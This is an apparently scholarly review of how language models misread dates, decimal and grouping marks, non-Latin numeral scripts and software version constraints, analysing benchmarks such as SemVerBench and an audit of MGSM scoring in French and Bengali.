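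The actual effect is probably smaller. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better in English than in German (66.7% against 64.3%), and Gemma 3 4B did about equally well in both. GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Arabic, where one of the formats also uses slashes with the day first. The scoring may even have removed the effect, because the judging instructions were to accept every valid interpretation listed in the key. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it disagreed with the majority of human graders in 13% of the cases checked. Without results by format, the data can't show whether ambiguity contributed.

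### Asking models which month it is

*Date Fragments* takes the same approach to scoring. When asked for the date 60 days after 05/01/1225, a model can answer either 6 March (counting from 5 January) or 29 June (counting from 1 May). The second answer should be 30 June, so a model that read the date as 1 May and counted correctly would be marked wrong. Accepting both readings is fair to the models, but the score doesn't show which reading they used.

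Date Format Inference, which a volunteer contributed to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations on GitHub, directly tests whether a model can infer the order of day and month from context. It has 100 questions such as this one: Jane's lecture is on 3/6/2028 and Anna's is on 25/11/2028, so in which month is Jane's? Because there is no 25th month, the second date shows that the day comes first, and the answer is June. GPT-3.5 got only about 30% right and seemed to assume that the month comes first. These are convention errors, even though the text contains enough information to settle the order.

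GPT-3.5 did much better when the unambiguous date came first. This may be because a language model processes text from left to right. By the time it reaches 25/11/2028, it has already computed its hidden states for 3/6/2028 and can't revise them, although it can still combine the two dates when it answers. The test asked for only the month, so the model couldn't reconsider in writing. OpenAI's policy was to reject most tests on which GPT-4 scored above 90%, so GPT-4 probably made such errors too. Both results are weak evidence about current models.

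Conventional software can solve the same problem with a few explicit rules. The program in *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* first checks whether either number is too large to be a month. If that doesn't settle the order, as with 01/02/03, it looks for an unambiguous date elsewhere in the document. If it finds none, it assumes the day comes first, unless the user has changed this setting.

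More recent evidence on what models assume is indirect. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the answer that is correct for the United States, compared with the 26% expected from overlap with other countries' answers. Instruction tuning increased this preference. One question was "What is the common format for dates?", but the researchers give no separate result for it, and describing the usual format is a different task from interpreting a given date.

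Naming the country in the prompt had mixed effects in one study. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested whether five small models adapt dates, times and numbers, including decimal and thousands marks, when translating between English and German. When the prompt asked for British English instead of just English, Qwen3-4B's score on dates translated from German rose from 64.1% to 74.9%, a 30% reduction in errors, but its score on times fell from 74.7% to 37.7%. The average for direct translation across all models and tasks hardly changed.

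Kaye's scoring program accepted both British and American order when checking a date's value, because it had no way to determine which order a model had used. It awarded a separate point for a correct format. The improvement on dates may therefore reflect a more suitable format, and the scores don't show how often a model swapped the day and the month.

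## Experiments that change only how numbers are written

A new date format usually changes both the tokens and the convention, so experiments with dates rarely separate their effects. Numbers allow a stricter test because an experimenter can rewrite 922,436.38 + 4,359 with different marks between the digits, or with digits from another script, without changing the arithmetic.

### When 4.359 is over four thousand

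The numeral 4.359 means a little more than four in the United States but four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine in Germany, where the point groups digits and the comma marks decimals. *Notations Around the World* (Libbrecht, 2010) gives the example of 1.001, which a German reading a web page might take for either 1 + 1/1000 or one thousand and one. Treating the point and the comma as equivalent would not remove the ambiguity, because each is also commonly used to group digits.

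Libbrecht's remedy was a public census of mathematical notations, begun in 2009, in which every entry shows an extract from a widely used textbook. Even specialists had been wrong about foreign conventions. Russian textbooks showed that Russian and French authors write binomial coefficients the same way, although several papers had stated that they write them in opposite ways.

The General Conference on Weights and Measures, which governs the metric system, allows either the point or the comma as the decimal mark but only spaces for grouping digits (CGPM, 2003). Following this rule would remove the ambiguity in numbers, since 4.359 could only mean a little more than four, but few people follow it outside technical writing.

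Most numbers are still clear. A number is ambiguous between the two conventions only if it has a single point or comma, with one to three digits before it (not just a zero) and exactly three after it. The point in 12.5 or 9.11 can't be a grouping mark because fewer than three digits follow it. In 922.436,38, which has both marks, the comma comes last, so it must be the decimal mark and the point a grouping mark.

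### The same sums in six formats

*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, January 2026) is the most controlled test of these conventions. The researchers wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in six formats and gave them to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to reply with only the answer.

The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how much each format lowered the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The regression also accounted for the model, the problem, the operation, the prompt and the number of tokens per digit. The coefficient for the format that swaps point and comma is −2.259, which multiplies the odds by e^−2.259, or about 0.10. A model that was right 90% of the time in the American format, with odds of 9 to 1,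 would be right about 48% of the time in the swapped one.

| Format | Share of formatted numbers in training text | Odds relative to the American format |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 (American) | 63.3% | 1 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 (Indian) | 9.5% | 0.26 |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
| 922.436,38 (swapped) | 6.6% | 0.10 |

The number of tokens can't explain the difference between the first and last rows. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits both formats at the same places, into 922, a mark, 436, a mark and 38, so the only difference in the model's input is that the tokens for the two marks are swapped. Claude's tokenizer is not public, but it uses 12 tokens for the whole sum in either format.

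Rarity doesn't explain the ranking well either. The format with an apostrophe is the rarest in the four public text collections that Reddy and colleagues sampled, but it did better than three more common ones. It differs from the swapped format only in its grouping mark. An apostrophe has no other meaning inside a number, whereas a point is the decimal mark in most of the text that models learn from, so a model may be more likely to misread the point. It may also matter, as Reddy and colleagues suggest, that groups of digits separated by points often occur in internet addresses, which aren't used for arithmetic.

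Reddy and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. In the swapped format, Claude and GPT-4o mostly made what they call arithmetic errors, a category that includes every wrong value. If a model reads 4.359 as a little more than four instead of 4359, it will answer 922.440,739 instead of 926.795,38, and this counts as an arithmetic error even if the addition is correct. These errors therefore don't show that the models understood the numbers but failed at the calculation, as Reddy and colleagues interpret them. The arithmetic was the same in every format, so any additional errors in the swapped format must come from the notation. Reddy and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers would be right under the American convention, which would identify the convention errors.

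Few of these sums are ambiguous as written. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, the second number is ambiguous by itself, but the first shows which convention applies. The researchers had also removed 55 sums whose numbers did not clearly fit one of the formats. When a model misread one of the remaining numbers, it usually had enough information to read it correctly.

### Hints and worked examples

The penalties in the table combine errors in reading a format with errors in writing it. In three of the four prompting conditions, the model had to answer in the same format as the question, so a correct value in the wrong format counted as an error. When the researchers accepted answers in any format, most of the large models handled formatted numbers nearly as well as plain ones.

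Two of the conditions offered help, one with a hint that named the decimal and grouping marks and the other with two solved examples. Reddy and colleagues conclude that examples help greatly and that hints have a negligible effect, since the coefficient for the hint is only −0.075.

But a regression coefficient compares a condition with a reference condition, which here is the easier task in which any format was acceptable.

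| Condition | Coefficient | Odds relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in any format (reference) | 0 | 1 |
| Answer in the same format | −0.793 | 0.45 |
| Same format, with a hint | −0.075 | 0.93 |
| Same format, with two examples | 1.694 | 5.4 |

The fair comparison for the hint is with the condition that also required answers in the same format but gave no hint. The difference in log-odds is −0.075 − (−0.793) = 0.718, and e^0.718 is about 2.05, so the hint roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. It made up for nearly all of the loss from the format requirement.

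The share of errors the hint removes depends on the model's accuracy without it. If a model was right half the time without the hint, doubling the odds of a correct answer would raise its accuracy to 67% and remove about a third of its errors. At a starting accuracy of 80%, it would remove a little under half of the errors, and at 20%, about a sixth. The hint states only the convention, so uncertainty about the convention probably caused a substantial minority of the errors in this condition. Some of that uncertainty would have been about how to write the answer. But a model can fail to use the hint, so convention errors may remain even with it.

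The examples multiplied the odds by about 12 compared with no help. They show how to read the marks and also how to round and lay out the answer, and the error analysis suggests that the guidance on rounding and layout mattered a lot. The examples almost eliminated Gemini's wrongly formatted answers, and most of its remaining errors were wrong values.

### Twenty other numeral scripts

Reddy and colleagues also wrote the 336 sums in 20 other numeral scripts. Most of these scripts have ten digits that work exactly like 0 to 9 but have different shapes. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, 1729 is १७२९. With the rest of the question in English, the four large models' accuracy fell by 66 to 87% on average.

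The models could usually read the digits. When asked only to convert numbers to ordinary digits, Claude got all 30 test numbers right in 18 of the 20 scripts, GPT-4o and Llama in 16 each, and Gemini in 13. The arithmetic task was harder partly because the models had to write only the answer, in the same script, so they couldn't first convert the numbers in writing. The experiment therefore shows that models do badly when they must read, calculate and write in an unusual script in one step. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether writing out the conversion first would restore the models' accuracy.

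Help with reading the digits made only a modest difference. Naming the script had no noticeable effect. Translating the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script raised the odds of a correct answer by about 45%. Translating the whole question and adding a list that matched each digit with its ordinary equivalent raised them by about 79%, the most of any prompt. Reddy and colleagues say such prompts can greatly narrow the gap, but a large gap would remain even for Perso-Arabic, the least affected script. Its odds were only 28% of those for ordinary digits, and a 79% increase would bring them to about half. The regression also leaves out Gemini, which was nearly always wrong, and the five scripts on which the models did worst. Since the list gave the models the equivalent of every digit, unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

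Tokenization accounts for part of the effect. A digit in most of these scripts takes three bytes, and a tokenizer may need several tokens for it. In the regression, each additional token per digit lowered the odds by about 18%. In an extreme case, a tokenizer that puts three ordinary digits in one token might split each unfamiliar digit into three, which would lower the odds by about 41% by the same estimate. The script itself had a larger effect. With tokens per digit held constant, Devanagari lowered the odds by 86%.

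Chinese did worst, with the odds of a correct answer about 3% of those for ordinary digits. This result isn't comparable with the others because the Chinese questions used number words instead of digits, and Chinese groups large numbers by ten-thousands. In one question, 3,826,995 is written as 382 ten-thousands and 6,995, with every part in words. Such units can cause errors even without arithmetic. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, found error rates of up to 20% when Llama 3.1 8B translated numbers with large units between Chinese and English.

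Exact matching may also have increased the losses, because a correct answer in Western digits would count as wrong. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test of reading Bengali land records, reports for example that GPT-4o mini used Western digits for 97 of 107 documents, although the prompt and answer key used Bengali digits. The test's scoring marked these answers wrong whatever their value. Separators between digits can cause the same problem. The scoring program in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) rejected correct Greek answers such as 17.500, which means seventeen thousand five hundred.

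In a broader test of number formats, *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) gave five open models word problems in which the same quantity appeared as a decimal, fraction, percentage, number word, scientific notation or converted unit. A strict scoring program made the models look very inconsistent, mainly because it couldn't read scientific notation written with a multiplication sign. With that corrected, the models solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems in their standard form and 84.8% to 98.1% in every form. Some drop is expected, because each additional version of a problem gives a model another chance to fail.

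Mistral Small 4 still had a real weakness with converted units. It got only 69.9% of those problems right, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. Misreading a grouping point as a decimal point also makes a number wrong by a power of ten (a thousand), so a power-of-ten error alone is not enough to identify a convention error.

### Are single-digit tokens better?

Among the large models in the test of formats, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on formatted numbers even when it could answer in any format. It is also the only one of the four whose tokenizer gives every digit its own token, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that this contributed. If so, Gemini's result would be a counterexample to the view, found for instance in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, that single-digit tokens are consistently better for arithmetic.

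The explanation fits the results badly. Gemini's tokenizer also splits plain numbers into single digits, so if single-digit tokens were the problem, Gemini should also have done poorly without the marks. Qwen3-4B also receives numbers as single digits, yet its peak accuracy was the highest of the four small models for which Reddy and colleagues report results by format, and was comparable to that of the large models.

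To support their suggestion, Reddy and colleagues cite *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025), which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on unformatted numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With its reasoning limited to a minimum, Gemini got 82.2% of additions and subtractions exactly right, the best result among the seven models tested with little or no reasoning. Gemini had some advantage because it still used about 108 tokens per problem, compared with 22 or fewer for the others, but its single-digit tokens evidently did not prevent it from adding well.

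Kreitner and colleagues also trained small models (117 million parameters) that differed in how they represented numbers. The table shows how often the models' answers were exactly right.

| Representation | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
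| One token per number | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

Single-digit tokens were clearly better than three-digit tokens for arithmetic, but they made each problem longer, which took more computation. The third method, which Kreitner and colleagues call BitTokens, was better on both counts. It represents any number as a single token that carries the 64 bits computers normally use to store it. But BitTokens did much worse than either kind of ordinary token at averaging a list of numbers. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that writes an answer one digit at a time can work it out in steps, while a model using BitTokens must produce the whole answer at once.

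*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* makes a similar argument about why single-digit tokens help. A model that writes the answer 578 as one token must choose correctly among a thousand possible tokens, and in training it gets feedback only on whether the whole token was right. With single-digit tokens, it makes three choices among ten digits and gets feedback on each. On this view, how the answer is tokenized matters more than how the question is tokenized.

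The researchers tested this by training small models to add three-digit numbers, varying the tokens of the question and the answer separately. Models that answered in single digits learned quickly and reliably however the question was tokenized, unlike models that answered in one token. The best models that answered in one token reached 98.9% accuracy when the question was in single digits, but 85.3% when it was in three-digit tokens. These models wrote numbers with the units first, which makes carrying easier, so the result may not transfer directly to ordinary addition.

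Differences in how models tokenize numbers can therefore distort comparisons between them. The same researchers surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mention number tokenization. Another 83, or 69%, compare models that tokenize numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

Kreitner and colleagues' tests of large models also bear on the 9.11 mistake. Even with reasoning switched off, every model correctly picked the largest or smallest number from a short list at least 95.8% of the time, and many lists contained numbers that differed in only a few digits. The tests didn't single out pairs like 9.9 and 9.11, but the results suggest that by 2025 large models had few general problems comparing decimals, however they tokenized numbers.

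### Localising numbers between English and German

Translation requires a model to switch between conventions for writing numbers. The English number 123.456 should become 123,456 in German. If a translator keeps the point, a German reader will read the number as a thousand times too large. *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021) reported that translation systems of the time often left decimal and thousands separators unchanged.

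Kaye's August 2026 study of English and German used 700 inputs from European Parliament proceedings, medical documents and news commentary. It tested five small models, three of which were built for translation. Each item was worth up to two points, one for its value and one for its format.

Kaye compared direct translation with three other strategies. The first put the rules for both languages in the prompt, including each language's decimal mark. The second asked the model to work step by step. The third, post-editing, extracted the numbers, dates and times from a direct translation and corrected them separately. The table gives the share of points lost, averaged over the five models and both directions.

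| Strategy | Numbers | Dates | Times | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 38.4% | 55.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| Rules in the prompt | 37.2% | 53.0% | 49.8% | 46.7% |
| Step by step | 50.6% | 71.2% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Post-editing | 73.1% | 83.3% | 62.8% | 73.1% |

The rules were the only strategy that helped, and they removed just 3% of the errors on numbers, 4% on dates and 10% on times. Kaye describes the overall improvement as statistically significant. This is true for prompts that specified British English and the German used in Germany, but for prompts that named only the languages, the p-value was 0.0106, above the study's threshold of 0.0083.

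If the models had failed mainly because they didn't know the conventions, the rules should have helped much more. However, small models may be poor at applying rules even when they have them. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. With direct translation into German, Qwen3-4B lost 8% of the points for numbers, while the smallest translation model lost 78%.

The poor results for the other two strategies are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues had found post-editing the most reliable method for translating numbers between Chinese and English, but in Kaye's test, two of the translation models kept repeating the example sentence from the post-editing prompt instead of processing the text. Qwen3-4B's score on numbers dropped from about 90% to about 50% with both strategies. Losing one of the two points on nearly every number would produce such a score, so a problem with extracting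 or checking the answers may be partly responsible.

Many of the mistakes Kaye describes have nothing to do with competing conventions. Models turned "14 Uhr" (two in the afternoon) into 2:30 pm, or dropped the day from a date. One translation changed 17/02/2014 to "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four", which has the wrong format and the wrong year. Kaye doesn't count how often each type of mistake occurred, so it is unclear how many of the errors on numbers came from failing to change a point or comma.

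## Version constraints, where the convention is stated

When a model misreads a date or a number, it is often unclear whether it chose the wrong convention or applied the right one badly. This is less uncertain with software version constraints, because the question can state the convention and a program can compute the correct answer. If the model still answers incorrectly, it seems at first to have failed to apply the rule.

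### How versions and constraints work

Developers usually number software releases with whole numbers separated by points, such as 1.2.3. To compare two versions, a program compares their first numbers and moves on to the next only if those are equal. It treats each as a whole number, so 0.9.10 comes after 0.9.2. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*, Python's rules add zeros to the shorter version, so 2, 2.0 and 2.0.0 are the same version.

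Most software depends on packages that other people wrote. A version constraint specifies which versions of a package a program accepts, and a resolver is a program that finds versions satisfying the constraints. In npm, the package manager for JavaScript, `>=1.2.7 <1.3.0` accepts 1.2.8 but not 1.3.0. Python's `~=2.2` accepts 2.2 and any later 2.x version. In Cargo, the package manager for Rust, `^1.2.3` accepts versions from 1.2.3 up to, but not including, 2.0.0.

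Package managers largely agree on how to order versions, but they write and interpret constraints differently. There is "no standard uniform constraint algebra", according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for a library that handles several package managers. For example, the constraint `1.2`, with no operator, has a different meaning in each of npm's *semver(1)*, Cargo's *Dependency Resolution* and Microsoft's *package versioning* for NuGet.

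| Package manager | Meaning of `1.2` | Accepts 1.2.5 | Accepts 1.9.0 | Accepts 2.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | at least 1.2.0, below 1.3.0 | yes | no | no |
| Cargo | at least 1.2.0, below 2.0.0 | yes | yes | no |
| NuGet | at least 1.2 | yes | yes | yes |

The string is ambiguous by itself, but naming the package manager settles what it means.

### 240 questions with computed answers

*SemVerBench* has 80 questions each for npm, Cargo and Python, all asking whether a version satisfies a given constraint. A quarter of the questions come from official test suites. Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed the rest when asked for difficult cases.

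The researchers discarded the models' proposed answers. They ran two independently written programs on every question and kept only the questions on which the programs agreed, which guards against bugs in either program. In the forum thread *PEP 440*, for instance, a contributor mentions a bug in Python's own library, which failed to match version 1.1.a0 with `==1.1.0.*`. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results.

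The researchers tested six models in June 2026. Accuracy ranged from 80.1% for GPT-4o to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 57.1% for always answering "false". On the official test questions, which are public and may have been in the training data, the models scored 92.8% to 99.4%. The other questions were meant to be hard, so the overall error rates don't reliably indicate how often the models err in everyday use.

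Most of the errors came from a few rules. The table's last column gives each group's share of the six models' total errors, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer | Questions | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, comparison with an incomplete version | 1.0.5 and `>1` | false | 27 | 59–63% | 26% |
| npm, comparison with an incomplete version | 1.0.1 and `>1` | false | 20 | 80% | 10% |
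| Python, releases just before or after the one named | 1.0.0.post1 and `>1.0.0` | false | 35 | 60–84% | 29% |
| Python, matching the start of a version | 2 and `==2.0.*` | true | 7 | 19–95% | 8% |

The models did much better with some other rules that look just as awkward. In npm and Cargo, `^0.2.3` accepts versions from 0.2.3 up to but not including 0.3.0, and `^0.0.3` accepts only 0.0.3. The models answered between 81% and 100% of questions about such rules correctly.

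### Why 1.0.5 does not satisfy `>1`

For a `>` constraint, Cargo compares only the fields that the constraint gives, so `>1` means 2.0.0 or later and `>1.1` means 1.2.0 or later. The models tended to answer that 1.0.5 satisfies `>1`, as if the constraint were `>1.0.0`.

That answer would be right in Python and Ruby. The Python Packaging User Guide gives `>1.7` as a constraint that allows 1.7.1, and by the same rule `>1` allows 1.0.5. RubyGems, Ruby's package manager, compares the version directly with the one in the constraint, and Ruby's *class Gem::Version* treats missing fields as zeros. By the definition used here, the models made a convention error, even though the convention was not in doubt. The error may not have come from Python or Ruby, since filling in zeros is a natural way to read an incomplete version.

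The scores suggest that the models made this mistake consistently. In Cargo, five of the six models scored 62% or 63% and the sixth scored 59%. In npm, all six got exactly 16 of 20 questions right. Always giving the more common answer would score 56% on these Cargo questions, and the researchers conclude that the models did little better than guess, but guessing would probably have produced more varied scores. If all the models filled in zeros, their scores would be similar, because they would be right whenever both readings give the same answer and wrong whenever they differ. Checking whether the models failed the same questions would test this explanation, but *SemVerBench* doesn't report that.

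If this confusion caused all the errors on incomplete versions, it would account for about 37% of the six models' errors, and about 14 of Claude Opus 4.6's 23 errors (62%). These are upper limits, because some of the errors may have had other causes.

The models took some account of which package manager the question was about. When a Cargo constraint had no operator, they got 83% to 100% of the questions right, although npm interprets such constraints differently. There were only six of these questions, but the results suggest that the models knew some of Cargo's special rules and either didn't know or didn't use others.

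Differences in documentation may have contributed. Cargo's *Specifying Dependencies* explains what `1.*` means but only lists `> 1`, leaving the explanation to a separate chapter and the Docs.rs documentation of Cargo's version library. npm's documentation states that `>1` does not match 1.0.1, but the models still got some of the npm questions wrong.

### Special cases in Python

In Python, `==2.0.*` accepts any version that starts with 2.0. This includes version 2, because Python fills in the missing zero, and 2.0.post1, a post-release that makes a minor correction to version 2.0. The main benchmark had only seven questions about such constraints, so the researchers wrote 67 more. All six models answered the 34 ordinary cases correctly. Of the 33 unusual cases, 26 depended on filling in zeros or accepting a post-release, and the correct answer to all 26 was "true". Claude Opus 4.6 got all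 26 right, GPT-5.1 got none, and the other OpenAI models and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12 to 15.

GPT-5.1 got 7 of the 33 unusual cases right (21%). It missed all 26 whose answer was "true", so it must have answered "false" every time. It may have misread Python's rule, as the researchers believe, or it may have rejected any unfamiliar combination of version and constraint.

GPT-5.1's answer would be right if the task were to compare text, since the string "2" doesn't begin with "2.0". The error doesn't look like confusion with another package manager. In npm, the version 2 is incomplete, and npm's function for repairing incomplete versions turns it into 2.0.0, which starts with 2.0.

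The questions about releases just before or after the one named are more mixed. Python places 1.0.0.post1 after 1.0.0 but makes an exception for `>1.0.0`, which doesn't accept it. A model that answers "true" has followed Python's ordering and missed the exception. That answer would also be wrong in Ruby, where, according to *Gem::Version*, letters mark a version as a pre-release, which comes before the finished release. In Python, a similar exception stops `<2.0` from accepting the pre-release 2.0.rc1. Ruby has no such exception, so "true" would be right there, and the mistake counts as a convention error. *SemVerBench* doesn't report how many errors there were of each kind. On these 35 questions, every model scored below the 91% it would have got by always answering "false".

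### Supplying the rule

The researchers then tried three kinds of help. They put the relevant rule in the prompt, gave the model a tool that checked the constraint with the official resolver, or told the model to work in steps by rewriting the constraint as a range, writing the version out in full, and checking whether the version fell within the range.

| Model | Original accuracy | Errors recovered with the rule | Errors recovered with steps | Errors recovered with the resolver |
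|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 100% | −17% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 71% | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2% | 72% | 10% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.4% | 54% | −7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 60% | 10% | 100% |

Across the six models, the rule removed about 71% of the errors, while the steps removed about 4%. The changes with steps are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same test. The researchers ran each kind of help only once and reported accuracies as whole percentages, so the individual shares are approximate.

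Adding a rule at the start of a prompt doesn't change the characters of the version or the constraint, and probably doesn't change how the tokenizer splits them. With the rule, the models could answer most of the questions they had missed, so for those questions they must already have had adequate access to the digits.

The researchers take the failure of the steps as evidence that the models needed the right rule in context rather than more reasoning. This seems right, because the first step already requires the rule. A model that treats `>1` as `>1.0.0` will write down the wrong range and get the wrong answer even if it completes the other steps correctly.

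Rules helped much less in Kaye's translation test, perhaps because the small models in it were poor at applying them. Even GPT-5.1 still made nearly half of its errors with the rule in the prompt. If the rule covered those cases, the remaining errors are more likely to be computation errors than the ones the rule corrected.

The size of the improvement may also depend on how the researchers supplied the rule. Giving a model only the relevant rule also tells it which special case to watch for. Someone who doesn't know that `>1` is a special case could not write such a prompt. Giving the model all of Cargo's rules, or an irrelevant rule as a control, would show how much of the improvement came from pointing out the special case.

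### Unused knowledge or missing knowledge

A model may fail to use a rule it learned in training, or it may never have learned the rule. Putting the rule in the prompt would help in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The researchers acknowledge this but lean towards the first explanation, partly because the models handled the basic forms of the same rules almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because a model can understand `>1.0.0` without having learned what Cargo does with `>1`.

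Their other evidence comes from hints added to 61 of the hardest questions. Each hint was either a tentative statement beginning "I think the answer is", which could be right or wrong, or a neutral hint with no useful information.

| Model | No hint | Right hint | Neutral hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 93% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 97% | 72% | 74% |
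| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 66% | 57% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 56% | 49% | 57% |

For Sonnet, the right hint removed 91% of the errors, and the wrong hint did no harm. The researchers argue that such a light hint is more likely to activate existing knowledge than to teach something new. But the hint revealed the answer to a true-or-false question. If Sonnet was unsure about the questions it got wrong and sure about the rest, it could have accepted the hint only when unsure, without knowing the rule.

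For the three OpenAI models, the wrong hint worked at least as well as the right one, so the hint's content can't explain the improvement. For GPT-5.1, the right hint removed 28% of the errors and the wrong hint removed 30%. The researchers suggest that any hint may prompt a model to recheck its answer, which might also account for part of the gain from supplying a rule.

A more direct test is to ask a model to state the rule without help, which the researchers leave to future work. A model that correctly explained that Cargo's `>1` means 2.0.0 or later but still accepted 1.0.5 would know the rule but fail to apply it.

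### Leaving the answer to a resolver

With the resolver, every model scored 99% or 100%. High scores are expected when a tool computes the answer, but the models still had to use the result. In 2 of 1,440 responses, a model called the tool and received the correct result but gave the wrong answer. The researchers recommend that coding agents, which are models that write and change software largely by themselves, always use a resolver for such decisions. When no resolver is available, they recommend that developers put the rule in the prompt.

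The experiment didn't test whether an agent would call the resolver unprompted. An agent might not call it for a constraint that looks as simple as `>1`. The agent must also choose the right resolver. The library documented on pkg.go.dev, for example, has a setting for which package manager's rules to apply. If an agent checked a Cargo constraint with Python's rules, the program would report that 1.0.5 satisfies `>1`, which is true in Python but not in Cargo, and the agent would repeat its earlier mistake.

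## Audits of benchmark questions and scoring

The questions about version constraints had unusually reliable answer keys, because two independent programs had to agree on every answer. Most benchmarks lack this safeguard. People or models write the questions and the key, and a short program extracts the final answer from a model's text and compares it with the key. A fault in the questions, the key or the program can make a right answer look like a reasoning failure. Auditors measure the effect by correcting the fault and scoring the models again.

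### How a French 2.000 became 2

GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems meant to be identical in every language. In November 2025, Peter and colleagues at Google traced nearly all of this gap to the test itself rather than to weaker reasoning in French.

The scoring program they examined, published on the data science site Kaggle, works in four steps:

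1. It looks for the word that introduces the answer ("Réponse" in French) and keeps the text after its last occurrence. If the word is missing, the answer counts as wrong.
2. It deletes every comma.
3. It takes the last number in the remaining text and treats a point as a decimal mark.
4. If the number contains a point, it deletes any zeros at the end, and then the point if nothing follows it.

This works for English, where 2,000 becomes 2000 and 12.00 becomes 12. French numbers often come out wrong.

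| Model's answer | Meaning in French | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | two thousand | 2000 |
| 2.000 | two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 | two thousand | 000 |
| 12,00 | twelve | 1200 |

The program applies an English convention to a French number, so the convention error is in the marking and not in the model's answer.

Peter and colleagues wrote a replacement that removes spaces, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and then deletes all remaining points and commas, so 2.000, 2,000 and 2 000 all become 2000. This is safe only because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. The replacement would turn 2.5 into 25, and the researchers warn others to revise it before using it for new tasks.

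With the new program and corrected questions, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, so the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The new program accounts for about 10 points of the French gain and the corrected questions for about 8, regardless of which change is applied first.

The researchers published separate results for each correction, which lets readers distinguish misread numbers from other faults. The table shows average scores across all eleven models in the study.

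| Language | Original accuracy | Gain from reading numbers correctly | Further gain from corrected questions | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8% |
| German | 92.3% | 0.0 | 6.1 | 1.6% |
| Spanish | 92.3% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.6% |
| French | 84.7% | 5.0 | 8.2 | 2.1% |
| Bengali | 84.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.5% |

In French, misread numbers account for about a third of the original errors and faulty questions for a little over half. In the six languages not listed, the new program made almost no difference.

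None of the eleven models gained anything in German from the new program. This is surprising, because German also uses the point to group digits, and Peter and colleagues name it alongside French as a language at risk. DeepSeek's two models gained nothing in French either. Presumably the models in these cases wrote their answers in a form that the old program could read, such as 2000. A faulty program therefore causes errors only if a model writes numbers in the affected format, and the format varies between models as well as languages.

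The new program also no longer requires the introductory word, so some of the gain could come from answers that lacked it. Such answers were probably rare, since scores in German, Russian, Thai and Chinese did not change.

Models often answered in Bengali digits, which the old scoring program did not convert. With that program, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2%, below the smaller Gemma 3 12B at 74.0%. Reading the digits correctly raised the 27B model's score to 86.4%, removing 75% of its errors, and correcting the questions raised it to 91.2%. The 12B model ended at 85.6%, so the old program had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

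The effects of the two corrections are harder to separate in Bengali. Reading the digits properly adds an average of 5.6 points with the original questions and 9.4 with the corrected ones. The models may have used Bengali digits more often when answering the rewritten questions.

### Mistranslated and ambiguous questions

Professional translators produced the original MGSM, but some of their translations changed the problem. In one question, "every second glass" costs less in the English version, but "each additional glass" costs less in the German translation. Another German translation asks how many girls are in the girl scouts instead of how many are not. A model that solves the German problem correctly gets a different answer from the one in the key.

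Some English questions were faulty too, and Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250. In one, Adrien earns $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. Lylah's original salary is $40,000 / 1.3, or about $30,769, so their new combined salary is about $99,077. The answer key gives $95,200, which is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien.

Other questions have two defensible readings. In one, Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday and "2 times more" on Tuesday, which could mean 50 or 75. This resembles notation ambiguity but arises from ordinary words.

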